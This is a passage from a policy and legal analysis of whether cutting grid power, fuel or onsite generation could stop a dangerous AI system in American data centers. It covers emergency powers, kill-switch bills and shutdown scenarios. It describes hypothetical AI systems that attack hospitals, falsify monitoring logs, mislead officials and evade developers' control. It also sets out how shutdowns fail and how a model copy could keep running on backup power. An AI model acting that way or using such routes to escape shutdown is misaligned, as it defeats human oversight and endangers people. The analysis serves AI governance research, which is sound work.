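The effect on a data center would depend on how it is connected. Microsoft's sites would keep drawing from PJM's grid if Crane shut down. At Comanche Peak, an order to shut down one reactor would leave the other's 1,200 MW, enough for the whole data center. If both reactors stopped, Amazon's site would switch to its generators unless it had arranged a supply from the grid. Other Texans would lose the 1,200 MW that the plant normally sends them, and the plant would start drawing grid power to cool its fuel. Shutting down the reactors would therefore be a poor way to stop computers that might have days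 of backup.

An off-grid site with several identical small reactors would be more exposed. If the NRC found a serious flaw in the design, it could order all of them, including any spares, to shut down at once, as it did with the five reactors in 1979.

The Department of Energy can authorize some reactors without an NRC license, including test reactors in a program it started in 2025. It has also offered some of its own land for AI data centers. An authority that wanted to shut down a reactor the department had authorized would have to go through the department, and an NRC order might have no force.

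### Stopping the fuel

Cutting off fuel deliveries wouldn't quickly stop a large American reactor, which usually replaces only about a third of its fuel at each refueling. If deliveries ended at a random moment in an 18-month cycle, the reactor could run for another nine months on average, or longer if the next batch was already at the plant.

Two reactors that refuel nine months apart could supply a data center for even longer. Without new fuel, one would stop within nine months of the cutoff and the other nine to 18 months after it. Either could supply 1,200 MW alone, so a data center like the one at Comanche Peak might keep its nuclear power for more than a year. By comparison, the gas in a short pipeline spur lasts minutes, and a typical tank of diesel lasts about two days.

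Small reactors vary more in how often they need fuel. Oklo has advertised designs that run for a decade or more without refueling. X-energy's reactors take in fresh fuel continuously, so they would depend more on the stock kept at the site.

Authorities have more control over fuel before a reactor starts. A plant operator can't load fuel without a license or federal authorization. Several of the new designs also need uranium enriched to 5% to 20%, which very few companies can make. The Department of Energy has been allocating some of its own supply to developers, so it could delay a new plant for years by withholding the first load.

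## Could these powers lawfully be used to stop an AI system?

Grid operators can curtail data centers only when the grid is in trouble, so their powers wouldn't normally apply to a dangerous AI system. Suppose a model running in a Texas data center is attacking hospital computers, and the staff can't stop it. ERCOT has 6,000 MW of quick reserve that day, twice the level at which it takes its first precautions. It can't order the site onto backup power, because it hasn't used up its market services. The utility can't use its curtailment protocol either, because the Texas Legislature provided for its use only "during firm load shed". These limits are in the text of the law, which leaves little room for argument.

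The same data center could lawfully lose grid power if ERCOT happened to be shedding firm load, because the utility would have to cut off some customers and could include this site. But load shedding in Texas has to be non-discriminatory, so the owner might object if the utility chose the site because of its software. Power would also return when the shortage ended.

Grid powers might also apply if the AI system endangered the grid itself, for example by making the site's demand swing by hundreds of megawatts. A grid operator can respond to a dangerous load without knowing the cause.

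### Can the utility simply open the breaker?

A utility can physically disconnect a large data center at any time, but it has a legal duty to serve its customers. The Texas Utilities Code requires a utility to serve every consumer in its certified area and to provide "continuous and adequate service". Other states impose similar duties.

Under the PUCT's rules, a utility can disconnect a customer, after notice, for not paying or for using equipment that interferes with other people's service. It can disconnect without notice if someone has stolen power or connected without permission, or if there is a "known dangerous condition". Large customers' contracts may add other grounds.

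A court would probably limit the phrase "known dangerous condition" to electrical hazards, because it appears in a list that otherwise concerns meters and connections. Someone could argue that it also covers an AI system attacking hospitals, and no court seems to have decided the question.

A utility that unlawfully cut off a data center could face a large claim. Based on Thomas's estimate of AI revenue, a 500 MW data center would lose about $14 million to $16 million per day of downtime. Utilities' standard terms protect them from most claims over interruptions, but generally not from claims over deliberate misconduct.

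City-owned utilities must also respect customers' constitutional right to due process. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city utility had to give customers a chance to dispute their bills before it cut them off. The same utility now supplies xAI's Colossus 1. An emergency might justify disconnecting a customer first and holding the hearing afterwards, but the utility would still need a valid ground for disconnection.

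These legal limits don't matter if the customer agrees to be disconnected. A company that has lost control of its own model can ask the utility, or its landlord if it rents the building, to disconnect the site.

A court could also order the disconnection. The government would first need a legal claim against the company. A judge could then use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law, to make the utility help carry out the court's order. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers dialed on two phone lines, noting that the company was a regulated utility and that helping was little burden. Both points would apply to a utility disconnecting a data center, but this use of the Act would be new.

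### Emergency powers over electricity

Four other laws give the federal government or the governor of Texas emergency powers that might reach the breaker.

| Power | Trigger | Who can be ordered | Time limit | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War, or an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity or "other causes" | Grid operators, utilities and generators, including customers' backup generators | 90 days, renewable, if the order conflicts with environmental rules; otherwise no fixed limit | A request to the Department of Energy to reconsider, then a federal appeals court |
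| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The president identifies an actual or imminent attack on the grid, or a solar storm | NERC, its regional bodies, and any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure | 15 days, renewable if the president makes a new finding | No special route for emergency orders; the department can reconsider |
| Defense Production Act, section 101 | The president considers an order necessary "to promote the national defense" | Companies whose goods, services or facilities the government needs | None for a single order, but Congress has to renew the power periodically | An ordinary suit in federal court |
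| Texas Disaster Act | The governor finds that a disaster has happened or is imminent | State agencies, and people and property owners affected by the disaster | 30 days, renewable | An ordinary suit in state court |

Section 202(c) is the federal government's usual tool when the electricity supply is at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 that led the Department of Energy to issue orders under it, 23 of them caused by weather. Between 2000 and 2024, the orders either had power plants run or temporarily connected the Texas grid to its neighbors, and none cut off a customer.

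The section lets the department require "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity, all of which keep power flowing. The Congressional Research Service reads these terms as covering almost any temporary change to how the electricity system runs. On that reading, an order to deliver power to one place could include taking it from another. But the department doesn't appear to have used the section even to make a power plant reduce its output, and disconnecting a customer would go further.

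The trigger is a more serious obstacle. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, the federal appeals court in Washington considered the department's order that a Michigan coal plant stay open past its planned retirement. The court held on September 11, 2026, that section 202(c) covers only a risk of "substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply" that calls for immediate action by the department in particular. An AI system attacking hospitals doesn't cause a shortage of electricity, so it would not seem to qualify under this ruling, even though the statute's words "other causes" might otherwise cover it. Another appeals court could disagree, but a data center owner could choose to bring its challenge in Washington.

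During a war, the law also allows the department to issue orders without separately finding that an emergency exists. The department would still have to show that this power includes ordering a disconnection.

The Michigan case also shows how slowly courts can review these orders. The department issued its first order on May 23, 2025. Several states and environmental groups asked it to reconsider, but their requests failed automatically on July 28 because the department hadn't acted on them, according to the Department of Energy (2025). The court ruled nearly 16 months after the first order, which the department had renewed repeatedly. A data center's owner would ask a court to suspend the order much sooner, but without a suspension, an unlawful order could keep the site off the grid for a long time.

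### Backup generators in the winter of 2026

In January 2026, the Department of Energy began using section 202(c) for data centers' backup generators. On January 22, with Winter Storm Fern approaching, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators to be ready to use these generators. The department estimated that more than 35 GW of backup generation was unused nationwide, according to the American Public Power Association.

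ERCOT requested an order two days later and got it the same evening. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* let ERCOT direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run "as a last resort" before or during the highest level of energy emergency alert. It excluded generators serving critical needs, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centers and defense sites. The order expired on January 27.

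PJM received a similar order in May, after it had asked for permission to direct data centers with backup generators to use power from those generators. But news coverage has sometimes described such orders as cutting off data centers, as in E&E News' article on the May order, *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*.

ERCOT's instructions to customers show that the order was meant to reduce their draw from the grid. In its *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026), ERCOT said it would email each affected site an instruction to switch to its backup generators "to serve its facility load". A site whose generators weren't approved to run in step with the grid could comply only by disconnecting part of its load and powering that part itself. In either case, the site would draw less from the grid, but its computers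 could keep running.

ERCOT would email the instruction only to the customer. It didn't intend the utility to act even if a site ignored the email, although the utility could still disconnect the site during ordinary firm load shed. PJM, whose own order ran from January 26 to 31, planned to work through the utilities. Under PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), the utilities' account representatives would contact the data centers. PJM would announce the highest alert level once the utilities reported that they had tried to reach the sites.

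Unlike the backup order in Senate Bill 6, the federal order could apply to older data centers and override emissions limits. Under the amended version that ERCOT received on January 25, generators could run beyond what their federal permits allowed, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). A site that had used up its permitted diesel hours could therefore have kept computing on diesel during the emergency.

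The Department of Energy granted a request for rehearing of the Texas order on February 4, eight days after the order expired, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

Seven grid operators and utilities received orders of this kind last winter, and the department issued seven more over the summer. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much anyone had used the generators, though the American Public Power Association reports that backup generation ran in Florida in February. The courts haven't settled whether section 202(c) covers customers' own generators. But these orders fit the trigger in the Michigan ruling much better than an order against an AI system would, because they were meant to prevent an electricity shortage.

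### Attacks, national defense and disasters

Section 215A is the best fit for an AI system that attacks the grid. Congress added it in 2015, and no president appears to have used it. The president must first identify a grid security emergency, which can be "a malicious act using electronic communication" that causes, or is about to cause, serious disruption to the grid's essential equipment. The Secretary of Energy can then order, without notice or a hearing, whatever measures are necessary to protect the reliability of critical electric infrastructure.

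If a model were breaking into substation control systems, an order to disconnect its data center would seem to meet these conditions. The secretary might also be able to order the data center's owner to shut off its generators, because a site on the grid is arguably a "user" of that infrastructure. Shutting off the generators as well as disconnecting the site could stop the computing. Both conclusions are untested, and a company could argue that software acting on its own can't be "malicious". The attack also has to threaten the grid, so the section wouldn't cover a model that attacked only hospitals.

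The Defense Production Act can be used in a much wider range of situations. Section 101 lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. The Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, which could include hospitals. Under the Commerce Department's rules for the Act, an allocation order can prohibit the use of selected facilities. A president might therefore try to order an AI company to stop using a data center, without involving the grid.

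There are good arguments against that reading. The Act is mainly a way to get supplies for the government, and presidents have generally used it to increase or redirect production. In January 2001, for example, the federal government used it to make suppliers keep selling gas to a struggling California utility. The Act treats energy as a strategic material, but it provides that this designation creates no new power over the "mandatory allocation" of electricity. An order to the AI company would avoid that problem better than an order to its utility.

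A company might also be tempted to ignore the order, because the maximum fine for willfully disobeying it is $10,000. However, the penalty can also include a year in prison, and the government can ask a court for an injunction, which would carry heavier consequences if broken.

The governor of Texas has powers that depend even less on the condition of the grid. The Texas Disaster Act defines a disaster as widespread or severe harm, or an imminent threat of it, from "any natural or man-made cause", and it lists a "cybersecurity event" as an example. An AI system attacking hospitals across the state would probably qualify as a disaster.

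After declaring a disaster, the governor may "commandeer or use any private property" under the Act if he finds this necessary, with compensation for the owner. He can also control who occupies buildings in the disaster area and limit the sale and transport of "combustibles", which might include diesel on its way to a data center's tanks. The Act doesn't mention disconnecting a utility customer. The governor can suspend state agencies' rules that would delay the response, possibly including the PUCT's limits on disconnection. The duty to serve may be harder to set aside because it is in a statute.

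Texas courts have sometimes read these powers broadly. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court held that the Act let Governor Greg Abbott forbid local mask mandates during the pandemic. Seizing a data center would be a far more aggressive use, and the federal government might oppose it. The Justice Department has already intervened in the lawsuit over xAI's turbines, arguing that the military needs the computing they power.

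### Refusing a connection

Texas has shown that it can delay new data centers with much less legal difficulty. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reported on August 4 that Abbott had told the PUCT and ERCOT to examine every data center's request to connect to the grid. Projects that didn't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could be refused access.

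Abbott also halted new approvals during the audit. ERCOT expected to finish it by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. ERCOT doesn't appear to have published the results by December 5, so it is too early to know whether the state will refuse anyone.

An applicant in the queue is in a weaker legal position than a running data center. It has to meet the state's standards before it can get power, and a delay doesn't take away any service it already has. An operating site has a contract and continuing service, and the utility needs a recognized ground to cut it off. The audit concerned proposed projects, so it gave nobody new authority over operating sites.

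But the state can attach conditions to a new connection that continue to apply after the site opens. A state could require the owner of a data center to agree, before connecting, that the state has a legal right to disconnect the site because of a dangerous AI system. Texas would probably need a new law to do this, since its legislature told the PUCT to base its connection standards on costs, business development and reliability.

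City-owned utilities and cooperatives might be able to act sooner, because Senate Bill 6 doesn't limit their stricter terms to reliability. A cooperative could try to put an AI safety clause in its contract with a data center. A court would still have to decide whether the clause was a reasonable condition of electric service, and a developer might build elsewhere.

### Proposed powers over AI models

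Other proposals would give the government direct authority over AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for this in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's published framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends letting the government stop or discourage companies from releasing models that could well cause a catastrophe.

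On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

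The government would also have to convince a judge in Washington, D.C., according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Evidence could come from independent evaluators, who would have to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

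The attack on hospitals in the earlier example could meet these conditions, since it is a cyberattack that could kill people and the developer has lost control. But many dangerous models might not meet them, especially before anyone could show that the harm was imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic has since said it will revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

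In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also limit how quickly companies could use one model to build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself. Amodei still opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

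Blocking a training run could stop a dangerous system before anyone released it, but the October draft covers only release and use. Neither proposal is close to becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January.

Neither proposal appears to mention electricity. Both target the companies that develop AI, which makes sense while a company can still shut down its own model. But an order to the developer may achieve nothing if the model has escaped the developer's control, which is one of the three risks in the October draft. A judge might then have to order the building's owner to shut off its generators and the utility to open the breaker. The draft, as reported, has no special procedure for this, so the government would probably have to rely on the All Writs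 Act or one of the emergency powers.

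## Would cutting the power stop an AI system in practice?

No single switch shuts off AI, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies could turn off individual servers, but the most powerful systems run across many computers. Researchers rarely claim that control of the grid would be enough to stop a dangerous AI system.

The closest thing to such a claim comes from two papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down AI systems "relatively technically straightforward" if they run only in data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an "Off Switch" that countries would build together, meaning a general ability to monitor and restrict dangerous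 AI. Control over electricity would be only part of it.

The case for cutting the power as a decisive check starts with the fact that an AI system can't compute without electricity, even if it deceives the people who monitor it or finds flaws in their software. The largest data centers are also very hard to hide or move. Jesse Jenkins, who models energy systems at Princeton, called them "the largest single points of consumption of electricity in history" in an article that the AI Incident Database reposted.

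Both points are sound, but they make cutting the power a decisive check only if a dangerous system needs a very large site and the grid controls that site's electricity. Training a leading model does need a very large site. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running one takes far less computing, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible. A rack of 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kW, about as much as 100 American homes, and has enough memory for a very large model. A site would need nearly 600 such racks to reach 75 MW, the level at which Texas usually starts treating a site as a large load. Onsite generation undermines the second condition, that the grid controls the site's electricity.

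### Arguments against relying on the plug

Colgan and colleagues, in a white paper from Brown University, call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They conclude that American officials couldn't lawfully do it fast enough, and that backup power might keep the AI system running anyway. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the obstacle they found as mainly legal, since a court order could eventually disconnect a site but might come too late.

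Other writers doubt that people would use the switch even if it worked. Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, suggests that AI systems may become as hard to turn off as social media or the internet. Anyone can unplug a router, but too many people depend on the network to shut it down. The essay *Un-unpluggability* adds that a system could gain power faster than people can react. It also raises the questions of who would do the unplugging and how they would agree to do it.

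The comparison with the internet is only partly convincing. Society may come to depend on AI in general without depending on any one model, and a hospital whose AI supplier shuts down might switch to another if it has prepared to do so. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it is building safeguards against the risks. The longer adoption outpaces safeguards, the more reluctant an official will be to order a shutdown.

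*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the policy research organization RAND, considers what the United States could do alone against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened human survival. Vermeer examines electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI that would hunt the rogue system, and finds none of them reliable. He leaves out cutting power to data centers because its effect is local, but he says such local options are probably critical to an overall strategy.

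His analysis of the pulses also suggests how a very broad attack on the electricity supply could backfire. He roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, while power lines might suffer more. Hospitals could then lose electricity while a data center with its own turbines kept running, if the turbines' controls survived.

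### What has to go right

For a grid cutoff to stop an AI system, six conditions have to hold:

1. Someone notices the danger in time.
2. The authorities know which sites the system is using.
3. Someone has the authority to order a cutoff.
4. The utilities carry out the order.
5. Onsite power runs out, or someone shuts it off too.
6. The system isn't also running somewhere else, because a power cut can't stop a copy at a site that still has electricity.

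Even if each of the six conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only 53% of the time. At 80% each, all six would hold 26% of the time. The conditions probably aren't independent. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system would try to cause several failures at once, for example by falsifying its monitoring data and misleading the people who could order a shutdown.

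The first two conditions may be the hardest to meet. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. Officials can't choose a building to disconnect until they know that.

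Colgan and colleagues use the example of a moderately dangerous system to show how the conditions can fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a colocation data center, where several companies rent space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending its owner false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the machines.

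A grid cutoff would work poorly in this case. It would cut grid power to every tenant in the building, and the agent would keep running on the backup generators along with the other tenants' software. Unplugging the firm's own racks would be faster and wouldn't affect the other tenants, but someone inside the building would have to cooperate.

The paper lists the possible responses in order of escalation: monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, having the data center's operator shut down the facility, cutting its network connections, and disconnecting it from the grid. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the costliest and least precise. But it can be weaker than the earlier steps, because the data center's operator can turn off the onsite generators and the utility usually can't. If the authorities turn to the utility because the operator has refused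 to help, the operator can keep the generators running.

### One model at three sites

The timing depends heavily on where a site gets its power. Suppose a company serves one model from three sites, each using 100 MW including cooling:

- **The diesel site** gets all its power from the grid. It has UPS batteries that last six minutes and enough diesel for 48 hours.
- **The gas site** gets 60 MW from its own turbines and 40 MW from another grid. Its controls let it run as an island, and it has no diesel.
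- **The off-grid site** gets everything from its own gas turbines. It stands in the territory of a third grid but has no connection to it.

In this scenario, the authorities have found all three sites, and both utilities open their breakers at the same moment, without warning. Nobody delivers more diesel, the gas keeps flowing, no generator fails, and the company doesn't shut anything down.

| Time after the cutoff | Diesel site | Gas site | Off-grid site | Total still running |
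|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 MW, on diesel | 60 MW | 100 MW | 260 of 300 MW |
| 24 hours | 100 MW, on diesel | 60 MW | 100 MW | 260 of 300 MW |
| Just after 48 hours | Dark | 60 MW | 100 MW | 160 of 300 MW |
| 30 days | Dark | 60 MW | 100 MW | 160 of 300 MW |

For the first two days, the cutoff removes only 13% of the power behind the model, and users might notice slower answers. After the diesel site shuts down, more than half of the capacity keeps running for as long as it has gas. If the government took three days to get a court order, the diesel site would shut down five days after the decision to act.

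The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If the gas site couldn't run disconnected from the grid, its turbines would probably trip when the breaker opened, and its computers would stop within minutes, when the batteries ran down. The cutoff would then remove a third of the capacity almost at once. If the diesel site received about 22 tanker trucks of fuel a day, it could keep running indefinitely, apart from breakdowns and permit limits.

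The diesel would also last much longer if the site shed most of its load. At half power, the tanks would last about four days. If staff kept only one rack and its cooling running, at an assumed 200 kW, the same fuel contains enough energy for more than two and a half years. A large generator wastes fuel at such a low load, so the fuel would run out sooner, but it would probably still last over a year. A 48-hour fuel supply therefore limits how long the whole data center can run, but someone determined could probably keep a single copy of a model going for much longer.

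Closing the gas valves as well would stop the gas site and the off-grid site within minutes or hours, depending on how much gas remained in the pipes. The diesel site would then be the last one running, although it normally depends most on the grid.

### What a grid cutoff can still do

Disconnecting a site is much more effective against a large training run. Suppose a company plans to train a model for 90 days at a 1,000 MW site, and a utility cuts off the site on day 30. With 48 hours of diesel, the company could complete two of the remaining 60 days. To continue, it would need either about 224 tanker trucks of diesel a day, which would be hard to miss, or another site with enough idle, tightly connected chips. The cutoff would delay the rest of the run, but the company could resume from its last checkpoint.

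That advantage weakens as companies build training sites with their own gas plants, but these plants still need fuel and trained staff. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that power companies and engineering contractors are getting more calls from data center developers whose turbines have broken down and who lack the expertise to run and repair them. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic also warned investors about fuel prices and pipeline constraints. An off-grid site may therefore still fail within weeks if its mechanics stop working, which would be far too slow for an emergency but would matter in a long standoff.

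Shutting off the cooling would also stop the computers, since they overheat within minutes without it. The generators normally power the cooling too, so a grid cutoff alone won't shut it off. Someone would have to open the breakers that feed the cooling equipment, which are usually inside the site.

The company's cooperation helps most, because the company can stop all three sites in the example within minutes, whatever they use for power. Axios reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, though researchers don't yet know whether these would stop a system designed to evade them. If the software brake fails but the company still wants the system off, its staff can shut down the generators and ask the utility to open the grid breaker. A grid cutoff is most useful then, as the final step of a shutdown that people at the site are helping with.

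### Designs for a stronger switch

A switch closer to the computers would work better, because all the power for a rack, whether from the grid, batteries or generators, passes through the same few cables just before it reaches the rack. A breaker there, downstream of the UPS, would stop the machines regardless of the power source. Some computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button that works this way, so that firefighters can enter without risk of electrocution.

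*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI paper, comes closest to a published design. It describes unplugging a data center from both its primary and backup power supplies so that a country can prove it isn't using its chips. Inspectors could check by measuring the site's power draw, accounting for its onsite generators, and perhaps using thermal imaging. Hot cooling towers at a site that is supposed to be off would be a clear sign of cheating.

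The paper also considers unplugging only certain chips or servers and confirming this with cameras or inspections. It recommends keeping AI chips and other important computing in separate data centers, so that an authority could shut down one without the other. This would help in the colocation example, where cutting power to the building would cut off every tenant.

In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) calls for mechanical breakers, with no internet connection, on the power inputs of the equipment itself. They would trip automatically, so neither the government nor the industry would decide when to use them. The location is good because the breakers would cut off onsite power too. The automatic trigger is the weak part, because a mechanical breaker can respond to current, voltage or heat, but an AI system attacking a hospital may use the same amount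 of power as one answering homework questions. Another device would have to recognize the danger and signal the breaker, which would complicate the design.

A new rule could also legally require a data center to stop computing when an authority declares an AI emergency. Current grid rules require it to stop drawing power, but nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal that joins the two duties. Such a proposal would need a separate trigger from grid emergencies such as the July heat wave, when the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

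The closest bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), deals with computing but not with electricity. Introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran in July, it would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from running. After a serious incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Government inspectors would verify the shutdown, onsite if necessary.

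The bill has gaps that a power switch might fill. It initially covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, which would probably exclude the mid-sized firm in the example from Brown. The developer that licensed the model might be covered, but it doesn't control the firm's machines. The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, less than the $27 million to $33 million a day that a 1,000 MW site earns by Thomas's estimate. The government could seek an injunction, but that would take time.

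Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. Governments are still at an early stage. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules that include a kill switch, an idea he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Five days later, he named a group of experts to work on it. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

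### False alarms

A stronger switch would do more damage when someone used it by mistake. If a monitoring system checked 100 large sites once a day and wrongly raised the alarm in one check out of 1,000, it would produce about 37 false alarms a year. If each false alarm shut down a 100 MW site for a day, the companies would lose $100 million to $120 million a year in revenue, based on Thomas's estimate. Real emergencies should be far rarer, so nearly every shutdown would be a mistake.

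Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rate would reduce false alarms to about one every 27 years. But the authorities would miss more real emergencies. If each check catches 90% of them, the two together catch 81%. A second check also takes time, which favors the AI system if it is acting quickly.

In addition to lost revenue, a sudden stop could damage hardware, as Crusoe argued in Texas, and a training run would lose any work done since its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, the average loss would be half an hour of work, which is minor compared with the idle time. Customers may suffer more. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, write that broader interventions tend to cause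 more collateral damage. They suggest that officials look for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident and find out in advance who controls it.

Supporters of a switch reply that it would make AI more useful. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust developers who can shut down their systems, just as good brakes let people drive faster. This is plausible if the switch rarely fails when needed and rarely triggers by mistake. A hospital would have less reason to trust a supplier whose data center shut down every few months over a false alarm.

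### Who else might use the switch

Someone could also trigger a shutdown on purpose. A remote switch that worked on every large data center would be an obvious target for a hostile government, a criminal gang demanding a ransom, or a rogue AI system trying to disable its competitors or the defenders' own AI. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The risk is real, but the claim is too strong in general because the outcome depends on how the switch works and who can access it.

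The grid would also be in danger. If an attacker opened the internal breakers at several Texas data centers at once, cutting 5,000 MW of demand, the grid's frequency might jump by about 0.75 Hz, judging from the 2022 loss of load in West Texas. The frequency rose roughly a third as much in that event. Even a legitimate shutdown of many sites would have to happen in stages unless the emergency left no time.

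A government could misuse a kill switch, for instance against a company that had offended it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, or when that would be justified. Requiring a court's approval would limit abuse but slow the response to a real attack.

A data center could have a manual breaker between the UPS and the computers that only a person standing beside it can open, so a hacker couldn't open it from abroad. The breaker might need two keys, one held by the company and one by a public official. A false alarm would then cut the power only if both people believed it. If the official could arrive within an hour, the computers at all three sites in the example would lose power 47 hours before the diesel site would have run out of fuel. But the company could refuse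 to turn its key. The authorities would then need a way to override the company, and police to get them through the gate.
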